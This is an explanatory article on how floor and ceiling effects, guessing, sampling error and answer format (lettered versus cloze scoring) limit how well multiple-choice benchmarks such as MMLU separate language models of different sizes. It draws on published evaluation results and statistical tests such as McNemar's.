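# Floor and ceiling effects in multiple-choice benchmarks: how well tests separate language models of different size

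## What does it mean for a multiple-choice test to separate models of different size?

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice test for language models. It covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, and every question has four options, so random guessing would score 25% on average. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced the test in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) and tried it on four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3. The three smaller versions scored 25.9%, 24.9% and 26.0%, and the largest scored 43.9%.

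The best models have since scored near the top of the scale on MMLU. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-4 at 86.4% in March 2023 and its o1 at 91.8% in December 2024. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts MMLU among the older benchmarks on which frontier models, the most capable of their time, match or beat people. Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Response drift across frontier large language models* that several models now exceed 90%, which limits the test's use for telling frontier systems apart. Results are similar on Global MMLU, a translated version. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) puts that model at 94.0%, averaged over 42 languages, and three other Claude models at 93.6%, 92.5% and 89.0%.

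The test still separates models well when they fall between the small versions of GPT-3 and today's best. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on the Metis-1.6 models, reports scores from about 40% to 77% for a set of openly available models. The same questions are far too hard for some models and too easy for others, so a score means little unless we know which case applies.

### Questions, scores and models

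A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking them, so that different models can take the same test. In one of MMLU's high-school mathematics questions, the model must choose whether the list from 25 to 100 contains 75, 76, 22 or 23 numbers. The correct answer is 76. Students collected MMLU's 15,908 questions from free online sources, including practice material for the US medical licensing examination. The test itself uses 14,079 of them, with at least 100 in each subject. The rest serve as worked examples or help researchers choose settings.

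Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-3 a line naming the subject, up to five solved examples, the new question with its lettered options, and finally the word "Answer:". The model assigned a probability to each of the letters A, B, C and D as the next piece of text, and the researchers took the most probable letter as its answer. This is the lettered format. In the alternative, the cloze format, testers score each option by the probability of its text. Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions. Wrong answers lose no marks, and the model cannot leave a question blank because the researchers always take its most probable letter. It will therefore answer some questions correctly even when it knows nothing about them.

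The test procedure can change a score by several points. The largest GPT-3 model's MMLU score fell from 43.9% to about 37.7% when Hendrycks and colleagues left out the solved examples. Published MMLU results include scores obtained with and without these examples, as Our World in Data's *Highest MMLU score achieved by an AI model, by country of origin* (2026) warns, so scores from different sources may not have been measured the same way.

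Model size usually means the number of parameters, the numerical values inside a model that training adjusts. Hendrycks and colleagues report that the four GPT-3 models had 2.7, 6.7, 13 and 175 billion parameters. Training compute, the total amount of calculation used in training, grows with both the number of parameters and the amount of text the model processes, so a small model trained on a lot of text can use more compute than a larger one trained on little.

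In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Developers usually then train the resulting base model to follow instructions and behave as an assistant. During training they save copies of the model, or checkpoints (Anthropic calls them "snapshots"), and a benchmark can compare checkpoints of one model as well as different models.

A model family is a group of models of different sizes that one developer has trained with similar data and methods. Gemma 4 is a current example, and Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* page offers its models in both base and instruction-tuned versions. A score ladder lists a family's scores from the smallest model to the largest. The first score ladder for MMLU came from GPT-3's 2020 results.

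Researchers like to compare models within a family because the larger model is normally more able, so a useful test should give it the higher score. This expectation is much weaker across families. Hendrycks and colleagues also tested UnifiedQA, which its developers had trained on other question-answering datasets. Its largest version, with 11 billion parameters, scored 48.9% and beat a GPT-3 model about sixteen times its size. Even the smallest UnifiedQA, with 60 million parameters, scored about 29.3%, more than the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3. A test that doesn't rank these models by size has not necessarily failed, because their training differed too.

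### The floor and the ceiling

Chance level is the expected score of blind guessing. With k options per question, it is 1/k, or 50% for two options, 25% for four and 10% for ten.

A floor effect occurs when models of different ability all score near chance, so the test doesn't separate them. A ceiling effect has the same result, but the models all score near the maximum. Both terms come from psychological testing. If preschool children take an intelligence test written for adults, many will score at or near the minimum, even though the children differ a good deal. If half of a class gets full marks in an exam, the teacher may learn that those pupils know the material but cannot rank them.

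Both definitions require that the models differ in ability. Three scores near 25% could also come from three equally weak models, in which case the test would have missed nothing. There is evidence that the GPT-3 models did differ. Hendrycks and colleagues compared the MMLU results with those on two easier benchmarks, HellaSwag (common sense) and SuperGLUE (language understanding), where the smaller models began well above chance and improved more steadily with size. The 13-billion-parameter model was more able than the 2.7-billion one, but the two scored almost the same on MMLU.

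An average over many subjects can also hide a floor effect in some of them. The largest GPT-3 scored 69% on US foreign policy but 26% on college chemistry. Its chemistry score was still at the floor, even though its overall score was well above it.

Headroom is the difference between a model's score and the highest attainable score on the test. The largest GPT-3 had about 56 points of headroom if 100% is attainable, but errors in the answer key can lower that limit. Human performance is a poor substitute for the highest attainable score. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert accuracy at 89.8%, partly from strong candidates' results in real exams and partly from educated guesses, and models have since passed that figure. People without special training, recruited online, scored 34.5%.

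Discriminative power is a test's ability to give reliably different scores to models that differ in ability. It depends on which models take the test. MMLU has little discriminative power for the three smaller versions of GPT-3 or the newest Claude models, but a good deal for the models in between. Researchers call a test saturated when it loses this power among the best models, at scores near its ceiling.

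The question format also affects how widely scores spread. When *Think Twice* tests its base models on MMLU in the cloze format, their scores run only from about 39% to 50%, a much narrower range than in the lettered format.

### How guessing compresses the scale

A simple model of guessing shows how much of a score comes from knowledge. Suppose that a language model knows the answers to a share q of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. It gets all of the first group right. The second group is a share 1 − q of the test, and with k options it gets one in k of those right. Its expected score is therefore

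score = q + (1 − q)/k

With q = 0 this is 1/k, the chance level, and with q = 1 it is 100%. Rearranging the terms gives

score = 1/k + q × (1 − 1/k)

The factor in brackets is the share of the scale between the score expected from guessing and a perfect score. It is 3/4 with four options and 1/2 with two.

A model that knows 20% of the answers and guesses the rest has an expected score of 40% on a four-option test and 60% on a two-option test. If more training raises its knowledge to 24%, those scores rise to 43% and 62%. The 4-point gain in knowledge appears as 3 points on the first test and 2 on the second because the model would have guessed some of the newly learned answers correctly anyway. A developer who compares the raw gains would conclude that the training had worked better on the first test.

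Solving the formula for q undoes the compression. The result is the chance-corrected score:

chance-corrected score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

With four options, an accuracy of 44% gives (0.44 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 0.25. If the guessing model holds, the largest GPT-3 could answer about a quarter of the questions without guessing in 2020 and guessed on the rest. The table applies the formula to every model size that Hendrycks and colleagues reported.

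| GPT-3 version | Parameters | Accuracy | Chance-corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2.7 billion | 25.9% | 0.012 |
| Medium | 6.7 billion | 24.9% | −0.001 |
| Large | 13 billion | 26.0% | 0.013 |
| X-Large | 175 billion | 43.9% | 0.252 |

A value just below zero, like the one for the medium model, means only that the model did slightly worse than the average guesser.

The guessing model is crude because it treats knowledge as all or nothing, while a language model that does not know an answer may still be able to rule out some of the options. Suppose it can always eliminate two of four options and picks at random between the other two. It will score 50%, and the formula will imply that it knows a third of the answers, although it was not sure of any. The estimate can also be too low, because a model that has learned a common misconception will choose the tempting wrong option more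 often than a blind guesser would, and can score below chance. So the chance-corrected score is best read as a position between guessing and a perfect score, and only loosely as the share of answers known.

The correction for guessing also can't remove a floor effect. It subtracts a constant from each score and rescales the result, which makes scores from two-option and four-option tests easier to compare. But it magnifies the random variation from guessing by the same factor as the differences between models, so the first three rows of the table are as hard to tell apart after the correction as before it.

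### What the two effects cost

Near either end of the scale, a real difference between models can fail to show up in their scores. At the floor, this is mostly a problem for developers who try training changes on small models first. A change may help, but if the models score about 25% with or without it, the developer has no reason to keep it.

Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, illustrate the ceiling effect. According to Stanford HAI, they scored about 1 point apart on MMLU and 9 points apart on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor from 2024 with ten options per question. Stanford HAI links the better separation to the larger number of options, but less lucky guessing cannot be the main reason. By the formula above, a 1-point gap on a four-option test corresponds to about 1.3 points of knowledge, which would produce a gap of 1.2 points with ten options. Most of the widening must come from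 the new test's content, which includes questions that demand more reasoning and extra wrong options that are hard to rule out with partial knowledge. GPT-4o had already reached 88.7% on MMLU, so relatively few questions remained on which it could pull ahead.

The opposite mistake is to treat noise as a real difference. *BTLM-3B-8K* (2023) presented a model with 3 billion parameters and reported that it outperformed other models of its size, and some with 7 billion, on MMLU. It scored 28.1%, while three other models of its size scored between 26.6% and 27.1%, and one of the larger models, Falcon-RW-7B, scored 26.0%. Under the guessing model, about 24 of BTLM's 28 correct answers per 100 questions were lucky guesses, as were about 25 of Falcon-RW-7B's 26. Some of the gap between them may still be real, since luck tends to even out over thousands of questions, but a ranking based on a point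 or two at this level needs a calculation of how far chance alone could have moved the scores.

Comparing stronger models requires the same calculation, particularly when the test is short. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested four commercially hosted models on 3,000 questions drawn at random from MMLU-Pro, then dropped every question on which any of the models returned an error, leaving 1,350. Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 2.8 points apart on these, which was not enough to establish which was better.

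## How small a difference between two models can a test detect?

A model's score depends partly on which questions happen to be in the test. Another set of equally good questions on the same subjects would give a slightly different score. The standard error measures how large this variation typically is. For a model with accuracy p on n independent questions,

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advised developers to report the standard error beside every score. The range from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it is a 95% confidence interval. If researchers drew many sets of questions and calculated the interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true accuracy.

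True accuracy here means accuracy over all questions of the same kind. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, calls this generalized accuracy and distinguishes it from benchmark accuracy, which covers only the questions in the test. A model that always gives the same answers has no sampling error in its benchmark accuracy. But most people who compare models want to know their generalized accuracy, so they need the standard error.

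When two models are scored independently, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. If both score about the same, this is 1.4 times the standard error of one model. A difference is significant at the 95% level if it exceeds 1.96 times the standard error of the difference, because equally able models would show a gap that large less than 5% of the time.

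With 1,000 questions and scores around 50%, each score has a standard error of 1.6 points and the difference between two scores has a standard error of 2.2 points, so the models must be about 4.4 points apart for the test to detect the difference. With 198 questions and scores around 90%, they must be about 5.9 points apart.

MMLU is much longer, so it can detect a gap of 1.0 point between two models that score about 27%. BTLM's lead of 2.1 points over Falcon-RW-7B is therefore probably not luck, but its lead of 1.0 point over the next-best model of its own size is borderline. Scores for single subjects are far less precise. In a subject with 100 questions, two models near 50% must differ by about 14 points for the test to detect a difference.

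Scores near chance are almost as noisy as scores in the middle of the scale. On a four-option test with 1,000 questions, two models scoring near 25% must differ by 3.8 percentage points for the test to detect the difference. Under the simple guessing model, this corresponds to a 5-point difference in the share of questions they can answer without guessing.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

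Models usually take the same test, and a question that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. An unlucky set of questions therefore lowers both scores, and much of the error cancels out in the difference. A paired comparison takes advantage of this by looking at each question separately. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't affect the gap. If the models differ in correctness on a share d of the questions, the standard error of the difference is approximately

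√(d/n)

Suppose that on 10% of 1,000 questions, only one of two models is right. The standard error of the difference between their scores is 1 point, so the test can detect a gap of about 2 points. For a gap that large, one model must answer about 60 of those 100 questions correctly and the other about 40.

The gain comes entirely from the models' agreement. If two models at 50% got unrelated sets of questions right, they would differ on half of the test, and the paired formula would give 4.4 points again. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many tests, the paired standard error of a difference was about as large as the ordinary standard error of one model's score. For two models near 50% on 1,000 questions, this gives a threshold of about 3.1 points. Disagreement as low as 10% is more likely between similar models.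 The top five systems in *PolyRoute* (2026), a twelve-language benchmark of routing decisions, differed on only 3.6% of the questions on average.

The usual significance test for such data is McNemar's test, which *Signs of Struggle* (2025) dates to 1947. Let b be the number of questions that only the first model gets right and c the number that only the second gets right. The version in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses the statistic

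(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 95% level. When b + c is small, researchers can use an exact version, which *MameLoshnLM* (2026) explains as a binomial test. It treats each disagreement as a coin toss and calculates how often a fair coin would give such a lopsided result. Both versions are slightly stricter than the simple formula. With 100 disagreements they require a split of 61 to 39, or 2.2 points on a test of 1,000 questions.

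Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026), in *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*, applied the exact test to 172 multiple-choice questions from Spanish medical examinations. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol answered 171 correctly and its GPT-6 Luna 168. Luna missed three questions that Sol answered correctly, and Sol missed none that Luna answered correctly. If the two models were equally accurate, three differences would all favour the same model a quarter of the time, so this is weak evidence that Sol is better, even before the researchers' correction for multiple comparisons. Jev, a model that returns only a probability for each option, missed 11 questions that Sol answered correctly and answered none correctly that Sol missed. This difference was significant after the correction.

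Even if all the disagreements favour one model, the exact test needs at least six to show a significant difference. GPT-6 Sol missed only one question, so no model could do significantly better than Sol on this examination.

Paired tests require each model's result on each question, but developers often publish only totals. *evalci* (2026) had only totals for the MMLU scores of nine models in Meta's report on Llama 3, so it treated the scores as independent. That choice is conservative, because a paired test could have found more of the gaps between neighbouring models significant, but not fewer.

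### How often a test misses a real difference

The smallest true difference that a test can reliably detect is larger than its significance threshold. If two models truly differ by 4.4 points and the threshold is 4.4, the observed gap will fall short about half the time. Researchers commonly want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which requires a true difference of 2.8 standard errors rather than the 1.96 used for the threshold. This minimum detectable difference is 6.3 points for two independently scored models near 50% on 1,000 questions, and 2.8 points for the paired models that differ on 10% of those questions.

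In one example, Miller calculated that a test needs 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference 80% of the time, and he suggests that new tests contain at least 1,000. The example assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' scores and no randomness in their answers. But models that write out their reasoning often answer differently from one attempt to the next, which adds a second source of error. For a test of 198 questions, Miller calculated that the smallest detectable difference is 13.2 points with one attempt per question and 7.5 points when ten attempts are averaged.

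Wang estimated how much pairing and averaging together help on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. To be distinguished, two models that score near 50% must differ by 11 points in an unpaired comparison with one attempt per problem, by 8 points in a paired one, and by 2 to 4 points in a paired one averaged over many attempts. Averaging doesn't help when the tester takes the most probable letter as the model's answer, because that answer is the same every time. None of these calculations covers variation between checkpoints of one model or between repeated training runs.

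### Small tests and scores near 100%

The thresholds above assume that scores from repeated tests would follow a bell curve (a normal approximation). In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) object to this assumption for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. They simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions for models whose true accuracy they had set. At 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time.

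The normal approximation is least accurate for scores near 0% or 100%. If a model answers every question correctly, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the score had no uncertainty. For GPT-6 Sol's 171 correct answers out of 172, it gives an interval from 98.3% to an impossible 100.6%. Madrid-García and colleagues used the Wilson interval, which stays between 0% and 100%, and obtained 96.8% to 99.9%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. They accept that the normal approximation works for thousands of questions, so they disagree with Miller mainly about short tests. Since the alternatives are easy to calculate and no worse on long tests, there is little reason not to use them.

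Models near the ceiling remain hard to separate even with a better interval. The standard error shrinks there, because p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 at 50% accuracy to about 0.02 at 98%, but the gaps between models shrink faster. If a new model makes half as many errors as an old one, the gap is proportional to the old model's error rate, while the standard error is roughly proportional to the square root of that rate. The table shows the result for independently scored models, using the normal approximation.

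| Old and new accuracy | Gap | Gap needed with 1,000 questions | Questions needed for the actual gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 75% | 25 points | 4.1 points | 27 |
| 80% and 90% | 10 points | 3.1 points | 97 |
| 90% and 95% | 5 points | 2.3 points | 212 |
| 98% and 99% | 1 point | 1.1 points | 1,134 |

The new model halves the errors in every row, but 1,000 questions are too few to detect the improvement in the last row. Pairing helps only to a limited extent. Even if the new model correctly answers every question the old one does, the exact test needs six questions that only the new model answers correctly. If the gap is 1 point, it takes about 600 questions to find six.

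### Why the number of questions can mislead

In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, Pall (2026) gave twelve models 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. Most were open-ended, but Pall marked each answer right or wrong, so the same statistics apply. All twelve models got 143 questions right and 5 wrong. These 148 questions, over a third of the test, did not separate any pair of models. Removing them would widen every gap in percentage points but would not change the result of McNemar's test, which depends only on the questions where two models disagree.

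Twelve models form 66 pairs, and 36 of these differed significantly at the 95% level. About three would do so by chance even if all the models were equally good. Pall therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% error rate by the number of comparisons. Only 15 or 16 pairs still differed significantly, depending on the random numbers used in the calculation. The correction is strict, and some of the other 20 or so differences are probably real, but the test does not show which.

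The study tested two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-OSS. The version with 120 billion parameters scored 77.1% and the one with 20 billion scored 76.8%, a gap of one question. They missed many of the same questions. Pall's figures for this overlap imply that on about 75 questions only one of the two was right, the larger model on 38 and the smaller on 37. A lead would have had to be about 17 questions, or 4 percentage points, to be statistically significant.

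Pall concludes that the extra parameters did not address whatever limits these models on the test. The result is too weak to show this, because the larger model could still have a true lead of up to about 4 points. The marking may also have hidden a difference, since it matched the models' answers to a reference text, which can fail a correct answer for its format. When Pall also accepted answers that another language model judged correct, both models scored 97.5%, so the test may have been too easy to separate them.

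Showing that two models are equally good to within some margin requires a different statistical test. According to *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), the number of questions needed depends on how often the models' results differ, not on how high they score.

Differences are also harder to detect when several questions share a source, because a model that misreads the source may get several of them wrong. Pall's 406 questions came from 34 documents. When he allowed for this, the number of significant pairs fell from 36 to 29. With the Bonferroni correction, it fell from 15 or 16 to 11. Miller found larger effects on two well-known tests. The correct standard error was about three times the simple one on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, and nearly twice the simple one on MGSM, which repeats the same questions in several languages.

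If each source supplies m questions and the correlation between results from the same source is ρ, the variance of the score grows by a factor of about

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Qiu (2026) tested this in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, using school mathematics problems generated from templates. Results on problems from the same template had a correlation of about 0.74. With ten problems from each of ten templates, this gives a factor of 7.7, so the 100 problems carry about as much information as 13 independent ones. In Qiu's repeated draws, the score typically varied by 9.2 points with ten templates and 2.7 points with 100 different templates.

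### How well very small subsets rank models

Running a full test on many models takes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for small subsets of questions that give nearly the same results. *tinyBenchmarks* (2024) estimated models' MMLU accuracy from 100 selected questions with an average error below 2%. The subset may still rank similar models in the wrong order.

Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, used the stored answers of several hundred models to compare each pair's order on a subset of a test with its order on the full test. Their measure is the smallest difference between two models' full-test scores at which the subset ranks the pair correctly at least 80% of the time.

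With ten questions from MMLU, this gap was 20 points for random selection and 12.5 points for the tinyBenchmarks method. Anchor Points, which groups questions by how similarly models respond to them and picks one from each group, did best at this size. But no method could reliably rank models less than 3 points apart on MMLU or 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro.

Careful selection stopped helping at about 250 questions, when random subsets of MMLU and MMLU-Pro did about as well as selected ones and all methods could rank models 2 points apart. With 1,000 questions, Anchor Points was the worst method. The researchers suspect that its groups of questions had become too uneven. Nearly half contained a single question, while each question from a large group had to represent many others.

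A gap of 2 points on 250 questions is much smaller than the thresholds earlier in this section, but it meets a lower standard, since the subset only has to put the right model first four times out of five. If two models differ in correctness on 20% of the questions, a true gap of about 2.4 points is enough to meet that standard with 250 questions, whereas a significant result requires an observed gap of 5.5 points.

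Models of the same size are harder to rank because their scores are closer together. Yauney and colleagues looked at 32 instruction-tuned models with 8 billion parameters, most of which scored between 27% and 40% on MMLU-Pro. With 25 questions, every method needed a gap of at least 5 points to rank two models, and 51% of the pairs were within 5 points of each other. With 1,000 questions, most methods could rank models 2 points apart, but 21% of the pairs were still too close to rank.

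## Why do small models score at chance, and what changes when they leave it?

ARC-Easy is a test of school science questions, most of them with four options. The small open model Pythia-1B scores 24.0% when it answers by letter, no better than blind guessing. If testers remove the letters and take the option whose text the model assigns the highest probability, it scores 63.4%. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) reported both results in *OLMES*, a proposed standard for testing base models.

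A model can therefore score at chance because it lacks the knowledge, or because it has some of it but cannot use the lettered format. A developer who sees only the 24.0% cannot tell which of these is the cause.

### One question in two formats

One ARC-Easy question asks what Earth's core is mainly made of and offers basalt, iron, magma and quartz. In the lettered format, the prompt includes all four options, and the model is marked correct if its most probable next token is B, the letter for iron.

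In the cloze format, the prompt contains the question and the word "Answer:" but not the list of options. The tester adds one option, such as "basalt", and calculates the probability the model assigns to it, then does the same for the other three. The option with the highest probability counts as the model's answer.

Options differ in length, which distorts a comparison of their probabilities. Models process text in tokens (words or parts of words), and the probability of an option is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose a model gives "magma", a single token, a probability of 0.10, and gives each of the six tokens in the correct option, "an alloy of iron and nickel", a probability of 0.5. The correct option then has a probability of about 0.016, lower than that of "magma", even though each of its tokens is more probable. Dividing the logarithm of each option's probability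 by its number of tokens corrects this. It is equivalent to comparing 0.5 with 0.10, so the correct option scores higher.

Options also differ in how common they are. "Whirlpool bath" is rarer than "bathtub" whatever the question. To allow for this, testers can divide an option's probability after the question by its probability after the word "Answer:" alone. If "magma" has a probability of 0.10 with the question and 0.001 without it, while "iron" has 0.08 and 0.0004, the question made magma 100 times more probable and iron 200 times, so the model's answer is iron. This correction for prior probability is called PMI (pointwise mutual information).

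In the table, P(a | q) is the probability of option a after the question, and P(a) is its probability without the question.

| Correction | Score of option a | Tests for which OLMES uses it |
|---|---|---|
| None | log P(a \| q) | BoolQ, WinoGrande |
| Per token | log P(a \| q) / number of tokens | None |
| Per character | log P(a \| q) / number of characters | ARC-Easy, HellaSwag, MMLU, PIQA, Social IQa |
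| Prior probability (PMI) | log (P(a \| q) / P(a)) | ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA |

Whether a model appears to be at the floor can depend on the correction. On the 500 science questions of OpenBookQA, Pythia-1B scores 20.2% with no correction, 28.6% per character, 30.4% per token and 40.4% with PMI. Gu and colleagues chose one correction for each test by comparing all four on 15 models, and on average the chosen correction scored within about a point of the best one for each model. *FineWeb2* (2025), which compares training data in many languages, instead divides by tokens because all its models split text the same way, and uses PMI for harder tests such as translated versions of MMLU.

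No correction solves all the problems of the cloze format. An option such as "none of the above" makes little sense when it is scored without the other options. Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, add that a model may assign a low probability to a genuine quotation from *Macbeth* simply because its English is unusual. The cloze format also takes four runs of the model for a four-option question, or eight with PMI, while the lettered format takes one.

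### Knowledge without the format

Gu and colleagues tested 15 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on ten tests and gave each model five solved examples. On ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, eight of the nine weakest models scored between 24% and 28% in the lettered format. In the cloze format, the same eight scored between 31% and 50%.

The exception among the nine was StableLM2-1.6B, which scored 50.6% with letters. Falcon-7B scored only 27.2%, despite having over four times as many parameters, so size alone doesn't determine whether a model can use the format. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) reports the same result among eight small instruction-tuned models. On ARC-Easy, Qwen2.5-0.5B did better with letters than without them, while TinyLlama-1.1B, with twice as many parameters,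 fell to chance.

For the first MMLU scores, Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-3 only in the lettered format, so the chance scores of its three smaller versions do not show that those models knew nothing about the 57 subjects. Pythia-6.7B, about the size of the second-smallest GPT-3 they tested, scores 25.4% on MMLU with letters and 37.7% in the cloze format.

A cloze score above chance does not prove knowledge either. *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that models can score misleadingly well without the question, presumably because some wrong options look implausible on their own. PMI partly guards against this by discounting options that are probable regardless of the question. Pythia-6.7B still scores 37.9% on MMLU with PMI, so its result probably reflects some knowledge.

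If a model scores at chance in both formats, lack of ability is the more likely explanation. Pythia-1B scores 50.4% with letters and 52.7% in the cloze format on WinoGrande, a two-option test of which noun fits a gap in a sentence. With 1,267 questions, neither score is significantly above 50%.

### How a model learns to use letters

Gu and colleagues tracked how one model learned the lettered format by testing checkpoints of OLMo-7B-0424 on MMLU. Early in training, the model scored above chance in the cloze format but not in the lettered format. Its lettered score began to rise after about 400 billion tokens and later overtook its cloze score, which levelled off. The finished model scored 54.4% in the lettered format and 42.4% in the cloze format.

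An earlier model of the same size, OLMo-7B, scored 28.3% with lettered answers and 40.5% by the other measure. The newer model scores 26 points higher with lettered answers but only 2 points higher by the other measure. Much of the larger gain must come from learning to use the letters, so the lettered scores alone would exaggerate how much more the newer model had learned about the subjects.

Some of the gain may still be knowledge that the cloze format doesn't measure. Strong models do much worse without lettered options. Llama3-70B scored 93.7% on ARC-Challenge in the lettered format but 69.0% in the cloze format, where it made nearly five times as many errors.

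Robinson and colleagues call the missing skill "symbol binding", the ability to connect each letter with the option beside it. They asked GPT-3 a question with the options pizza, lollipop and French beans, and it answered A, for pizza. When they put French beans first, it still answered A, which now stood for French beans.

To measure the skill, they gave several models 100 OpenBookQA questions with the options in all 24 possible orders, and recorded how often each model chose its most common answer to each question. A model that always picks the same letter will choose each answer in a quarter of the orders, so the floor of this measure is 25%. GPT-2 scored close to this floor. The largest GPT-3 scored higher, but only about half as high as Codex and the largest InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by training GPT-3 further on code and on following instructions, respectively.

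The extra training raised scores much more in the letter format than in the cloze format. On the full OpenBookQA test, GPT-3 scored 41.4% with letters and Codex scored 83.0%, a gain of about 42 points. In the cloze format with PMI, the gain was about 8 points, from 57.4% to 65.6%. Robinson and colleagues suggest that training on code helps models learn symbol binding, because programs often use names and indices to refer to items in a list. Training on code is not enough by itself, because a version of GPT-2 trained on code still scored near chance.

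### Does taking the better of the two scores bias comparisons?

OLMES requires testers to run both formats and report the higher score. This gives weak models a cloze score above the floor and strong models a lettered score that reflects their ability. But the higher of two noisy scores tends to be too high. If the two scores are independent and have the same true value, the higher one exceeds that value by 0.56 standard errors on average. On ARC-Challenge, which has 1,172 questions, this is at most 0.8 points. The bias affects only models that do about equally well in both formats, and it is smaller if their results in the two formats are correlated.

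A larger problem is that the rule often compares a cloze score with a lettered one. On ARC-Challenge, Falcon-7B leads StableLM2-1.6B by 49.7% to 47.3% when both get cloze scores. Under the rule, StableLM2 leads by 50.6% to 49.7%, because it can use the letters and Falcon can't. Neither gap is statistically significant if we treat the scores as independent.

Such reversals are more common on some tests than others. Among the 105 possible pairs of 15 models, ranking by the rule instead of by cloze scores reverses the order of 3 pairs on ARC-Challenge and 11 on Social IQa, a three-option test about everyday social situations. Nine of those 11 involve OLMo-7B-0424. Falcon-7B beats it by 60.1% to 54.9% in the cloze format, a significant lead on 1,000 questions, but under the rule, OLMo-7B-0424 leads by 76.1% to 60.1%.

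That 16-point gap reflects differences in both knowledge and format skill, as well as the wider range of lettered scores. The rule therefore works well for showing that a model is above the floor, and for comparing models whose better score comes from the same format. For other comparisons, readers need both scores.

Testers could instead fix the format in advance. *Global PIQA* (2025), a common-sense test in more than 100 languages, uses the cloze format for base models and asks instruction-tuned models to write out an answer. This avoids picking the luckier of two scores, but it still measures base and tuned models differently.

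Abbas and colleagues measured how quantization, which stores a model's parameters with fewer bits to save memory, affects scores on the same questions in cloze and lettered formats. One test, HaluEval, asks the model to choose between a correct answer and an invented one. Reducing SmolLM2-1.7B to 4 bits raised its cloze score on this test by 9.8 points and lowered its lettered score by 7.3 points, averaged over both orders of the options. Over 64 such comparisons, the changes in the two formats had a correlation of 0.10. If only random error had separated the formats, the correlation would have been about 0.77. The direction of an effect can depend on the format, so a developer should not rely on only one format when testing a change to a small model.

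### Some tests suit one format better

Lee and colleagues compared the formats on 22 newer models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Mistral families. The table gives average scores for prompts without solved examples.

| Test | Options | Lettered | Cloze |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 77.8% | 41.5% |
| MMLU | 4 | 63.6% | 40.1% |
| CommonsenseQA | 5 | 69.4% | 39.7% |
| HellaSwag | 4 | 34.4% | 70.8% |
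| PIQA | 2 | 60.3% | 78.0% |
| WinoGrande | 2 | 58.1% | 65.6% |

These models can answer with option letters, as their ARC-Challenge scores show, yet on HellaSwag they average only 9 points above chance. In HellaSwag, a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short text, which is close to what it practises in pretraining. Listing the continuations as lettered options makes the task less familiar. By contrast, a model needs to see the options to answer questions that begin "Which of the following".

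Solved examples narrow the gap, but ten were often not enough to close it. The strongest models in the OLMES results do not need the cloze format. With five examples, Qwen2.5-72B scores higher on HellaSwag when it answers with letters (97.5%) than in the cloze format.

Because questions within a test also differ, Lee and colleagues trained a small classifier to choose the format for each question, and accuracy rose. However, they say the classifier's input includes the index of the answer. If this means the correct answer, the answer key could influence how the tester scores the question, and some of the improvement might not reflect the tested models' ability.

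### A score near chance is not always guessing

A model that always picks the same letter also scores near chance. Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2024) found in *The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance* that GPT-2 answers A to almost every MMLU question. It gets nearly every question right when A is correct and nearly every other question wrong, so it scores 23.1% overall.

To expose this, the researchers made four versions of MMLU. The correct answer is never A in the first version, never B in the second, and so on. A model's score is its lowest result on the four. A blind guesser still gets 25%, but GPT-2 drops to 0.7%. Mistral drops from 39.3% to 27.3%, while Llama 3 loses less than 2 points. The researchers gave the models no solved examples. Robinson and colleagues found that such examples make models less sensitive to the order of the options.

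The effect can be even larger on a test whose answer key has a pattern. In HaluEval's original order, the correct answer always comes first. Abbas and colleagues report that SmolLM2-135M scores 97.5% in that order and 0.5% in the reverse order. In the cloze format, where order doesn't matter, it scores 47.6%.

MMLU's answer key is slightly uneven, with A correct for 23.1% of the questions and D for 27.0%, averaged over subjects. A model that switched from always answering A to always answering D would gain about 4 points without learning anything, and on a test as long as MMLU a gain that size is statistically significant. The three other small models in the BTLM comparison scored about 27%, roughly what a model would get by always answering D. A statistically significant difference between scores at this level is therefore not enough to show that one model knows more than another.

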